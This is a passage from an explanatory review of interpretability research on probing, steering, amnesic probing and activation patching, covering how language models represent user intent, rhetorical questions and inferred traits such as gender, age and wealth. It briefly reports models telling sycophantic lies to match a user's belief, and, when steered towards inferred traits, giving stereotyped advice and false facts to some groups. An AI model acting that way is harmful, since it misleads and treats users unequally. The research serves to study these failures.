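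*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, an earlier study that Kompella and Mahajan cite, found one refusal direction that works across languages. Kompella and Mahajan's results don't show that each language has its own, because a model could use different experts to reach a shared direction, with some of those routes less reliable than others.

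## Is the user's intent represented apart from the wording?

Translating a request changes its words but not what the sender wants. Kwon's experiments on intent, published in July 2026, instead vary what the sender wants while keeping the end of the message the same. Two people share something they have made, but one wants recognition and the other wants criticism. A probe could separate the two kinds of message just by detecting a word like "blunt", so the design of the messages matters more here than the probe.

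### Two opening clauses, one last sentence

Each message opens with a clause that shows what the sender wants and ends with "Okay, here it is", the name of an object and "It works now." Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each of the two intents, which gives 960 messages. Messages about the same object end identically, so any difference between their activations at the last token must come from the opening clause.

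Attention could still carry telltale words from that clause to the end, so Kwon kept one pair of wordings out of training at a time and tested the probe only on messages that used them. A classifier based on word counts, trained and tested the same way, was right 48 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. The table shows the probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, and in a control where Kwon deliberately let the wording leak.

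| Test | Layer 6 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings absent from training | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Leaked control | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the leaked control, the two intents had clearly different vocabulary, and the same wordings appeared in training and test messages, so the probe could score perfectly at layer 6 just by recognising familiar words. With unfamiliar wordings, it did not reach a perfect score until two thirds of the way through the model.

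A curve that is flat and close to its ceiling from the first layers can therefore indicate surface cues. The early curve for harmful questions has nearly this shape, and vocabulary accounts for much of it. But the shape alone isn't conclusive, because a model might compute an easy category within a few layers, and a curve might rise slowly only because attention takes several layers to bring a telltale word to the last token.

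Leaks can also lower a probe's accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired texts that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. When a random split divided pairs between the training and test sets, accuracy at layer 8 was 24 percent, presumably because the probe gave each test text its partner's label. Keeping each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56 percent. Kwon's messages are paired too, but each object appears in training with both intents, so matching messages by object neither raises nor lowers the probe's accuracy.

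The word-count baseline treats "be brutal" and "tear it apart" as unrelated, while a language model's embeddings already place words with similar meanings near each other. A probe could therefore learn that harsh words go with one label and then recognise new harsh words. This might explain the 74 percent at layer 6, though it fits the later rise to 100 percent less well. A classifier built on sentence embeddings, which represent the overall meaning of a text, would have been a stronger baseline.

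### Requests, warmth and unstated wishes

The probes might detect requests rather than intent, because people who want criticism ask for something, while people who want recognition may just share their work. Kwon tested this by turning the recognition messages into requests too, such as "please just celebrate this with me". In four models, the probes' peak accuracy was still 96 to 100 percent. The word-count baseline rose to 69 percent, because requests for celebration and for criticism use different words. The new messages rule out the explanation that the probes only detect requests, but they control for vocabulary less well than the original messages, so the two designs together are more convincing than either alone.

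Warmth is another possible confound, since people who hope for recognition tend to write warmly. Kwon reports that intent was still decodable when separated from warmth. Probes also detected the distinction in base models.

People often don't say what they want. In Qwen2.5-32B, a probe identified the intent with 99 percent accuracy when the message stated it and 93 percent when the model had to infer it. Kwon then tested cases where someone describes a difficulty and only the context indicates whether they want support or a solution. Probes scored between 71 and 86 percent across six models, against a baseline of 57 percent. With 40 messages per intent, the lower scores are weak evidence on their own, but the probes beat the baseline in all six models.

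Some intents can't be separated from their wording. Kwon also compared messages from people who wanted to vent with messages from people who wanted their problem solved, and word counts alone were enough to classify 79 percent of these messages correctly. Kwon points out that nobody can ask to vent without using words that express that wish. For such intents, no set of messages can show whether a model represents the intent apart from the wording.

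### When the words point the wrong way

Researchers can also make the cues misleading instead of removing them. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each request three labels for what it requires of an assistant that can use tools: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. Using 1,600 requests, they trained probes on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes got all three labels right 93 to 95 percent of the time.

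Another 220 requests contained misleading cues. One mentioned a report titled "Current Stock", said how many cables the report listed, and then asked for that number. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the answer is already in the message. The probes' joint accuracy on these requests dropped to about 60 percent, still 20 to 24 percentage points higher than the best of the text-only classifiers, which included one built on sentence embeddings. The activations therefore contain information that these text classifiers miss, but the drop shows that the probes also rely heavily on cues in the wording.

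Only part of this result concerns what the user wants, because Choo and colleagues used the verb alone to decide whether a message requests a change. "Find a hotel" therefore counts as a request for information, even if the user plans to book a room.

The same models did much worse when prompted to classify the 920 ordinary requests in words. Choo and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that does not reliably appear in their answers. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, while the prompt contained only four. Some of the difference may arise because four examples were too few to show exactly what the labels meant.

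### What the replies do with the intent

Kwon's evidence for such a gap comes from ordinary replies, so it doesn't depend on a labelling scheme. When the sender wanted recognition, Kwon counted a reply as honouring that wish if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback, and used a list of words and phrases to detect such offers. The probe identified the intent perfectly in all six models, but the replies varied widely.

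| Model | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Studies that look only at models' behaviour have found something similar. Many of the models tested in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) were much better at judging whether a reply suits the situation than at writing a suitable one.

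The size of Kwon's gap depends on how replies are scored. A second measure, which compared the meaning of each reply with typical acknowledgements and typical feedback, put the default figure for Qwen2.5-7B at 90 percent instead of 60, leaving almost no gap in that model. Kwon argues that this measure responds to tone and counts a warm reply as an acknowledgement even if it adds a few tips. That is plausible, but it means much of the gap consists of friendly replies with unrequested suggestions. Kwon also accepts that a considerate reader might sometimes offer a gentle note.

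Kwon steered the models by adding the logistic regression direction to the last token's activation at one layer (layer 30 in Qwen2.5-3B). An explicit instruction about what the sender wanted worked about as well, at 93 percent, and combining it with steering reached 100 percent. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure from 65 to 45 percent.

The logistic direction worked, which is surprising because the difference of means usually steers better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a range of directions, from one optimised for classification to the difference of means, with their strengths adjusted so that each disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the difference of means' steering effect. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect,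 and a direction between them usually had a larger effect than either.

In Kwon's experiment, the difference of means failed to steer the reply at the layer where the probe was most accurate, while the logistic direction succeeded at a later layer. Kwon concludes that only a direction that discriminates between the intents can steer the reply. But the two directions were tested at different layers, so the later layer might explain the success instead.

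### How specific is the steering?

To test whether any large enough push would change the replies, Kwon steered 24 messages towards criticism and then towards recognition, and counted how many more replies offered feedback in the first case. The learned direction produced a difference of 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Among 48 random directions of the same size, the largest differences were 13 and 15. The learned direction had a larger effect than any random one, but only by one reply in each model, and the behaviour is easy to disturb, since a random push can shift it in 13 of 24 cases.

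The direction might also just suppress feedback. When senders explicitly asked for criticism, steering towards recognition cut the share of replies with feedback from about 80 percent to about 10 percent in the two Qwen models, and from 68 to 42 percent in Llama. Kwon interprets this as the steered intent overriding the request. To support this, Kwon fitted a separate direction to whether replies offered feedback and found that its cosine similarity with the intent direction was only 0.09 to 0.13. But even two probes for the same category can have a cosine similarity that low.

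In Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, the effect of steering fades as the reply gets longer. When steered towards recognition, the model offered feedback in 3 of 24 cases with replies of up to 45 tokens. At 100 tokens it did so in 17 of the 24, because it acknowledged the work first and then began giving advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was just as large after Kwon removed the first sentence of each reply, so steering changed more than the opening words in that model.

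Kwon also had to search for a layer where steering worked. For two models, Kwon chose the layer on some messages and tested it on others, and steering still raised the figures from 70 to 100 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 53 to 87 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four models, Kwon chose and tested the layer on the same messages, which probably inflates the results. In the contrast between support and solutions, steering had no more effect than random directions.

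It is also unclear why some models act on the intent by default and others don't. Kwon preregistered a prediction that the intent direction would lie closer to the direction for acknowledging openings in models that already act on the intent. The cosine similarities were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.00 in those models and 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07 in the others. Kwon reports the test as inconclusive.

Almost all of these messages came from templates. A probe trained on them also correctly classified 23 messages written without a template, and steering raised the share of those messages in which the model honoured the user's wish from 62 to 100 percent. Kwon wrote those messages too, so they are weak evidence of how well the probe would work on messages from real users.

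### Rhetorical questions in two datasets

Text from social media is a harder test. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) probed for whether a question seeks information or makes a point. "Who would ever agree with this?" is worded as a question, but its writer usually wants to criticise something. The two datasets contained 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, all labelled as rhetorical or informational. The main experiments used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

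Trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit ones. When Yao and colleagues applied a probe trained on one dataset to the other, AUROC was still around 0.7 to 0.8. Researchers often take such transfer as evidence that a model represents a category in one consistent way.

Yao and colleagues then checked whether a transferred probe ranked examples in the same order as a probe trained on the target dataset. For trained probes, the rank correlation often fell to 0.5 or lower in deeper layers. They also compared the 20 percent of examples that each probe scored as most rhetorical, using the Jaccard index:

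$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two sets of top examples. The index was often below 0.2. On the Reddit test set, an index of 0.2 means that two lists of 97 examples share about 32, while random lists would share about 19. The overlap was somewhat higher for the questions the probes scored as least rhetorical, with an index of 0.3 to 0.4.

The top-scoring examples suggest what each direction responds to. For the difference-of-means directions at layer 48 of Qwen3-32B, the top example on the Reddit direction was a long argument about human self-importance that introduces each step with a question such as "Who but us cares?" Short, abrupt questions tended to score high on the Twitter direction. Its top example was a paragraph of legal advice ending with a joking question, and the same paragraph ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The second-highest example on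 the Twitter direction was a genuine request for clarification, which the dataset labels as informational.

Yao and colleagues conclude that rhetorical questions involve several directions, some for stance in an extended argument and others for the form of a single question. The examples fit this account, but there are only a few of them, and the Reddit and Twitter directions may both partly detect long paragraphs. The Reddit paragraphs averaged 58.5 tokens overall, while the top-scoring 1 percent averaged 189 under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction.

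### Whether there is one "intent direction"

Directions from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to 0.4, but they may still represent the same thing, because values this low can arise within a single dataset. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes for toxic comments, each on a different 500 examples from the same collection, and their average cosine similarity was 0.25. An activation has thousands of numbers, many of which hardly vary between texts, and probes can give those numbers quite different weights without classifying any text differently.

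Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose a better comparison, which takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here *w*~A~ and *w*~B~ are the directions of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted, with an R² of 0.98, how well a probe for one kind of truth would work on another. Ordinary cosine similarity had an R² of 0.56. The rank correlations for rhetorical questions measure nearly the same thing, so they are better evidence of disagreement between probes than the low cosines.

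Even so, disagreement between probes doesn't rule out a shared direction. Ying and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's belief. But a single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them. They conclude that general and specific directions both exist, and that training on one dataset may miss the general one. A probe trained on both sets of rhetorical questions might likewise find a direction that works for both.

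A direction that works across datasets could still be a combination of separate cues. If one direction detects extended arguments and another detects abrupt questions, a probe that adds them together will do well on both datasets, even though the model may never combine them. Ying and colleagues found that steering along their general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along specific directions increased it. So the direction that works across the most datasets may not be one the model uses.

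Steering can't identify a unique direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that some changes to an activation have almost no effect on later layers, so adding one to a steering vector gives a different direction with nearly the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors and found negligible differences in traits such as politeness. For sentiment in Llama, two standard ways of computing a steering vector gave vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar measured effects. That result is less persuasive than it looks, because vectors that point in largely opposite directions might have similar effects if neither has much effect, but the argument about later layers doesn't depend on it.

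Yao and colleagues' steering experiment has the same limit. Adding the difference of means from the Twitter data made Qwen3-32B write more rhetorical follow-up questions, and GPT-5.1 scored the results at around 7 out of 10 at the strongest setting. This shows that the direction can influence a question's form, but not that it is the only direction that can, or that it covers the kind of rhetoric in the Reddit arguments.

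A single label can also cover several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a user to please them, genuinely agreeing, and giving flattering praise are functionally independent inside a model. "Wants recognition" might combine pride in finished work, a need for reassurance, and a wish to avoid criticism. Kwon's direction separates two intents within one family of messages. To show that it represents the wish for recognition in general, researchers would need to train a separate probe on messages from each of several independent sources and find that the probes rank the same senders in much the same order.

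## What does a model infer about the person writing?

Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may reveal their age, their education or how much they know about job applications. Researchers call what a model infers about the writer its *user model*. Claude Opus 4.6 has replied in Russian to messages written in English, which suggests that a model can guess something about the writer and act on it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked more systematically for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a 40-layer chat model.

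### Probes trained on role-played users

Chen and colleagues found no suitable set of real conversations labelled with facts about the user, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an imagined user. In each prompt, they assigned the user one attribute and asked for a conversation that reflected it. The attributes covered four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three of socioeconomic status. The researchers dropped a non-binary class because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

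GPT-4 then inferred the attributes from the conversations. Its answers matched the assigned labels in 88 percent of cases for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues gave no figure for education, because GPT-4 could not assign a level unless the user stated it.

Two kinds of logistic regression probe were trained at every layer. For the *reading probe*, the text "I think the age of this user is" was added as the start of an assistant message, and the probe used the activation at its last token. The *control probe* used the activation at the last token of the user's message, with nothing added. The added text leads the model to name the attribute, so it may itself prompt the inference. The control probe is closer to ordinary use, since its token comes just before the model starts on the actual request.

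At their best layers, the reading probes classified 94 to 98 percent of held-out conversations correctly, and the control probes 91 to 96 percent. The reading probes were generally more accurate at deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they do more than pick up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because a probe that only detects telltale words can also become more accurate with depth.

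### What changed in the answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, steering each towards a different group by adding a probe's direction at layers 20 to 29 throughout the reply. They then used GPT-4 to match the replies to the groups, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

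| Contrast | Success with control-probe direction | Success with reading-probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Older adult or adolescent | 100% | 90% |
| Female or male | 93% | 80% |
| College or some schooling | 100% | 87% |
| High or low socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% |

The control probes gave better steering directions than the reading probes, although they were slightly less accurate. The differences in steering were small, between one and four questions per attribute, but all favoured the control probes. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes learned from tokens where the model was preparing for many different tasks, while the reading probes learned from a single task.

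Some of the changes were stereotypes that a reader might expect. For a first date, the model suggested jeans and a button-up shirt when steered towards "male", and skirts and dresses when steered towards "female". Steering also changed factual claims. When a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights. When explaining molecular biology to someone with "some schooling", the model used emojis and a comparison to the game of telephone. It also wrongly described a protein as the copy that a cell makes of itself, an error it didn't make in the version for college graduates.

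### The dashboard

Chen and colleagues built these probes into TalkTuner, a chat interface with a panel that shows the current reading for each attribute. Users can also set an attribute's value, which steers the chatbot as it rewrites its answer. Nineteen people tried the system while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

After six turns, the panel matched people's own descriptions of their age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. That figure is weak evidence that the panel can tell users apart, because the participants were so similar: all were adults with at least a college degree, and 11 of the 19 were women. A panel that labelled everyone a college-educated woman aged 18 to 64, regardless of what they wrote, would have scored above 80 percent. Over all turns, the panel was also more accurate for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent).

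The panel's mistakes are more informative. One man hadn't mentioned his gender, but the panel showed "female" and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. We would expect this if the probe tracked something that the reply depends on, but the same words in the conversation could also have caused both errors separately.

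Participants found further differences by changing the settings. Three of them got more detailed answers with the gender set to male. Another asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered the socioeconomic status setting. These are single observations from people exploring the controls, and nobody counted how often such changes occur. Several participants said they were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, but most wanted to see them anyway.

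### What the wording gives away

In October 2026, Garg trained classifiers on the same role-played conversations, using only counts of words and short runs of letters. These classifiers did about as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

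Every reading probe falls within the 95 percent interval of the wording-only score, and every control probe falls below the score itself. The user's turns alone gave 91 to 98 percent, so the clues are in the imagined user's writing and not only in the assistant's responses.

Some of these clues may have little to do with the attribute. GPT-3.5 generated all the released education conversations, and a classifier using word counts identified the education level in 97 percent of them, even though GPT-4 often couldn't tell. The classifier may have learned habits of GPT-3.5 that aren't evidence of someone's schooling. Garg tested for this by training on conversations from GPT-3.5 and testing on conversations from Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy was 88 percent for age, 76 percent for gender and 90 percent for socioeconomic status. Garg attributes these results partly to differences in the two models' styles.

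That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status better than gender. A classifier trained and tested on conversations Llama-2-Chat generated reached only 77 percent accuracy for gender, so changing the source of the training data made almost no difference. The users in those generated conversations probably reveal their gender less.

A small study of technical ability has similar problems. An independent researcher had ChatGPT write 400 requests for help with Python, half as a novice would and half as an expert would, without stating the writer's experience. A probe at layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B classified 88.3 percent of the test prompts correctly. But accuracy was already very high in the earliest layers, and the probe labelled a string of punctuation "expert" with complete confidence. The researcher suspects that the probes picked up patterns such as prompt length or a few frequent tokens.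 The probes also became unreliable in multi-turn conversations.

### Why a user model may exist anyway

Garg's result shows that the published accuracies can't establish that Llama 2 has a user model, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 lacks one. The role-play instructions practically guaranteed that the text would reveal each attribute. Accuracy based on the wording alone was therefore within 2 to 8 points of the maximum, too small a gap to reveal even an excellent representation of the user.

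Two other results from Chen and colleagues are harder to explain by telltale words in the training set. First, they gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known from profile labels. Without further training, the reading probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for men and women) of 85 percent, and the control probe 70 percent. Reddit users don't write like GPT-3.5, so habits peculiar to the role-play are unlikely to account for all of this accuracy. But some telltale phrases, such as "my wife", could appear in both sets. Testing Garg's wording-only classifier on the same comments would show how much such phrases contribute.

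Second, the model could name the attribute without any probe. When asked directly for the user's gender, it refused to guess in 88 percent of conversations. When Chen and colleagues listed the options and wrote the start of the answer, it gave the right gender 86 percent of the time. This test used no classifier trained on the labels, so the model itself must have connected the wording with gender. This shows that the model can infer gender when prompted, but not that it does so while answering a question about Hawaii.

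The steering results partly answer the objection. There is no obvious reason why a direction that marked only the quirks of the role-played text would change which flights the model offers, so the directions must carry something that the model connects with wealth, age or gender. But this could be the typical topics and tone of each group. The conversations with less educated users probably contained simpler language as well as facts about schooling, and GPT-4 could tell which group a reply was meant for if it was full of emojis and toys. Steering also doesn't show how much of this information an ordinary message would produce in the model.

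### Stated identities and stereotypes

A later experiment separates what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that the role-played conversations mix the two, because the model that wrote them often expressed an attribute through stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each begins with an introduction that either states an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or gives none. The user then asks for six pieces of advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as beer for men.

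Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on the introductions, and included a "no information" class. The training data therefore never paired a hobby with a gender. If a probe moves from "no information" to "female" when a user mentions clothing design, the connection must come from the model. A word-count classifier trained on the same introductions would have learned nothing about clothing design.

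Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B all inferred attributes from stereotypes, especially gender and race, when the user had stated none. For some groups, the stereotype outweighed the user's own statement, and all three models made inferences about gender that contradicted what the user had said. Steering with a probe's weights moved the model's representation of the user back towards the stated identity.

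A second measure needs no probe. It compares the probabilities of the words that could follow the inserted sentence "I think the gender of this user is". This gave broadly similar results, so the inferences are not just an artefact of training a classifier. But both measures rely on that inserted sentence, so they have the same weakness as the reading probes. After six questions about stereotypically female hobbies, a model may complete the sentence with "female" by association, without having represented the user as a woman when it answered those questions.

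### Tracing a guess to single neurons

To follow such an inference through the model, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks instead of features from a learned dictionary. They found that about 200 neurons were enough to account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, which made neurons about as economical as SAE features. Each neuron *v* gets a score for its contribution to the output:

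$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = a_v \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here *a*~v~ is the neuron's activation and *m* is the total score of the most likely next tokens. The derivative measures how much *m* changes with a small change in *a*~v~, with the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed at their recorded values.

This method has to start from an output token, but models rarely state what they have inferred about a user. Arora and colleagues therefore used what they call a "relatively contrived" set-up. In one prompt, the user describes lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The researchers write the beginning of the reply, up to the field for gender, and the model fills in "Male". They then trace that word back through the network.

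Researchers looked for neurons whose contribution differed between male, female and non-binary users. One neuron at layer 24 of 32, whose description mentions gender markers, separated male users from the others perfectly. It contributed 5.2 percent of the output score for men and 1.0 percent for everyone else. A neuron at layer 18 associated with gender identity and pronouns separated non-binary users from the others almost as well. The best neuron for female users had an AUROC of only 0.90.

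A neuron that late in the model may only be helping to produce the word "Male", which every traced reply for a male user required. The selection also included neurons that probably carry no information about the user. Seven of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users are ones that Arora and colleagues exclude from their other circuits because they are active on every dataset. The paper reports steering experiments for questions about state capitals but none for gender, so it is unknown whether changing these neurons would change the model's guess.

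Arora and colleagues also note that the inferences are not stored at a fixed token position. If this is generally true, a probe at the end of the message could miss an inference that the model represents at the word "weights" and uses only when a reply requires it.

### What better data would look like

As a remedy, Garg proposes data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the model can infer the attribute only from the text. Researchers need clues that a simple classifier can't learn from the probe's training examples but that the language model can interpret using its own earlier training. As an invented example, researchers could train a probe for age on messages from users who state their age, then test it on messages such as "I retired the year my granddaughter started school." Neplenbroek and colleagues use this kind of design,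 although their templates are far from natural conversation.

Probes for a writer's traits should use labels from real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trains probes on conversations from participants whose details are on record, and never divides one participant's conversations between the training and test sets. In some later layers of Gemma and Llama models, the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer, on nearly all the datasets. These baselines are easy to beat, and some of the groups compared were far apart, such as users aged 18 to 24 and those over 55. Young and old people also ask about different things, so a probe could do well by detecting the topic. A fairer test would compare people who ask about the same topic, and would compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the wording of the same conversations.

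Such a dataset should also include users whose interests conflict with what they say about themselves. Researchers should take probe readings both at the end of the user's message and after a question about the user. They should then check whether the model's unsteered replies match the probe's reading in the conflicting cases. Many real messages reveal nothing about the writer's age or income, so a good probe should often return "no information".

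## When does a readable category begin to affect the answer?

A probe may correctly read a user's expertise from layer 5 even if the model makes no use of that information afterwards. Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a study in which researchers could use activity in much of the visual system to decode what a person was looking at, but only some of those areas predicted how the person categorised it. To find where a language model starts to use a category, researchers change its activations at one layer and measure the effect downstream. They can remove the category, add a direction for it, or copy in activations from another input.

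### Removing the category

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that a model may not use information that a probe can easily read. They studied BERT, an early Google model that learned by guessing hidden words in a text. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies along the classifier's directions.
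3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

For a single direction *w* of length 1, step 2 replaces the activation *h* with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Removing anything can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer in a setting where the input included the word BERT had to predict. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly 94 percent of the time.

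| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Kind of name, such as person or place | 94% (86%) | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 7% | 12% |

Probes could tell where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. The result in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal did almost as much damage. To check that removing part of speech hadn't destroyed something else, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step, and accuracy recovered completely.

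A property that is unused at the last layer may still matter earlier. When the researchers hid a word and BERT had to predict it from context, removing information about phrase boundaries hurt its predictions most in layers 5 to 7 of 12. Removing part of speech hurt them most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only in the later layers. A category can affect the output several layers before it is easiest to read.

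Removal can also be incomplete, because this method removes only what a linear classifier can find. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn. The accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points, so those layers had recovered most of the information. If removing a category changes nothing, the model may not need it, or may still hold the information in another form.

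### Adding a direction

When steering changes the output, later layers must respond to the added direction. However, an ordinary message might never move the activations that far. A large change to the activations in a random direction can also change the output, as it did in Kwon's experiments on intent.

A failure to steer the model is just as hard to interpret, because the model may not use the direction the probe found. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two different sets of directions classified errors in medical answers almost equally well, so accuracy was not enough to choose which set to steer with.

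*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how much of a truth probe's direction affected Gemma-2-9B's outputs. It used a sparse autoencoder to find the features the probe drew on, then switched off groups of equal size. Switching off features important to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of outputs, compared with 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random features. The features most aligned with the probe and those with the most influence on the model overlapped by only about 12 percent.

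Steering can therefore fail where another intervention works. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of a grammatical property, steering along a probe's direction had no effect on the model's answers at any strength. Copying a whole activation from one test item to another did affect them, but the layers where this worked differed between base and instruction-tuned models. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports a similar contrast for geometry problems, but it used a probe to measure the effect of copying and the model's output to measure the effect of steering, so its results for the two methods are not directly comparable.

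### Copying an activation

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in the property of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the Louvre prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and record how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.
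4. Record how far the answer moves towards "Paris", and repeat for other layers and positions.

A good measure is the logit difference *m*, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The share of the difference that a patch transfers is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Louvre}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

The following numbers are invented. Suppose *m* is 4 for the Louvre and −5 for the Colosseum, and a patch moves it from −5 to 3.1. The effect is 8.1 divided by 9, or 90 percent. A full set of patches in a 32-layer model might look like this:

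| Position of the copied activation | Layer 5 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the landmark's name | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Last token of the prompt | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The information starts at the landmark's name, and attention moves it to the end of the prompt. At layer 32, a probe might still identify the landmark from its name, but no layers remain to carry that information to the answer. The 100 percent in the last cell is guaranteed because the model computes its next token from that activation alone, so copying it would transfer the whole answer for any pair of prompts.

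The prompts determine what the patch tests. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would trace the language of the text, and copying from "The Colosseum is in the country of" into a version that ends in "the city of" would trace which fact the model has to recall. None of these patches would find a component that does the same thing in both runs.

Patching one place at a time can also miss a category that the model uses. If the answer depends on two pieces of information at different positions, copying only one may change nothing. If two components carry the same information, disrupting one may have little effect because the other makes up for it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching misses in an idealised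 case with simple linear connections. For a class of possible interactions, the method cannot detect 30 percent of the dimensions when there are two sites, or 71 percent when there are five.

The choice of measure also affects the layer at which a category seems to start acting. Raising a token's raw score by 2 can add anything from 1 to 40 percentage points to its probability, depending on where it started, so a gradual rise in the score across layers can look like a sudden switch in the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, which is the gap between two answers' raw scores. But they advise checking both scores, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the score for "Rome" without raising the score for "Paris".

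### Expertise inferred over a conversation

In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (September 2026), Okamoto and Sarti compared the depth at which a category is readable with the depth at which it affects the answer. The category was the expertise of the model's conversation partner, which the model had to infer gradually. They built ExpertCollab, a collection of conversations about planning research in which language models played personas with four levels of expertise.

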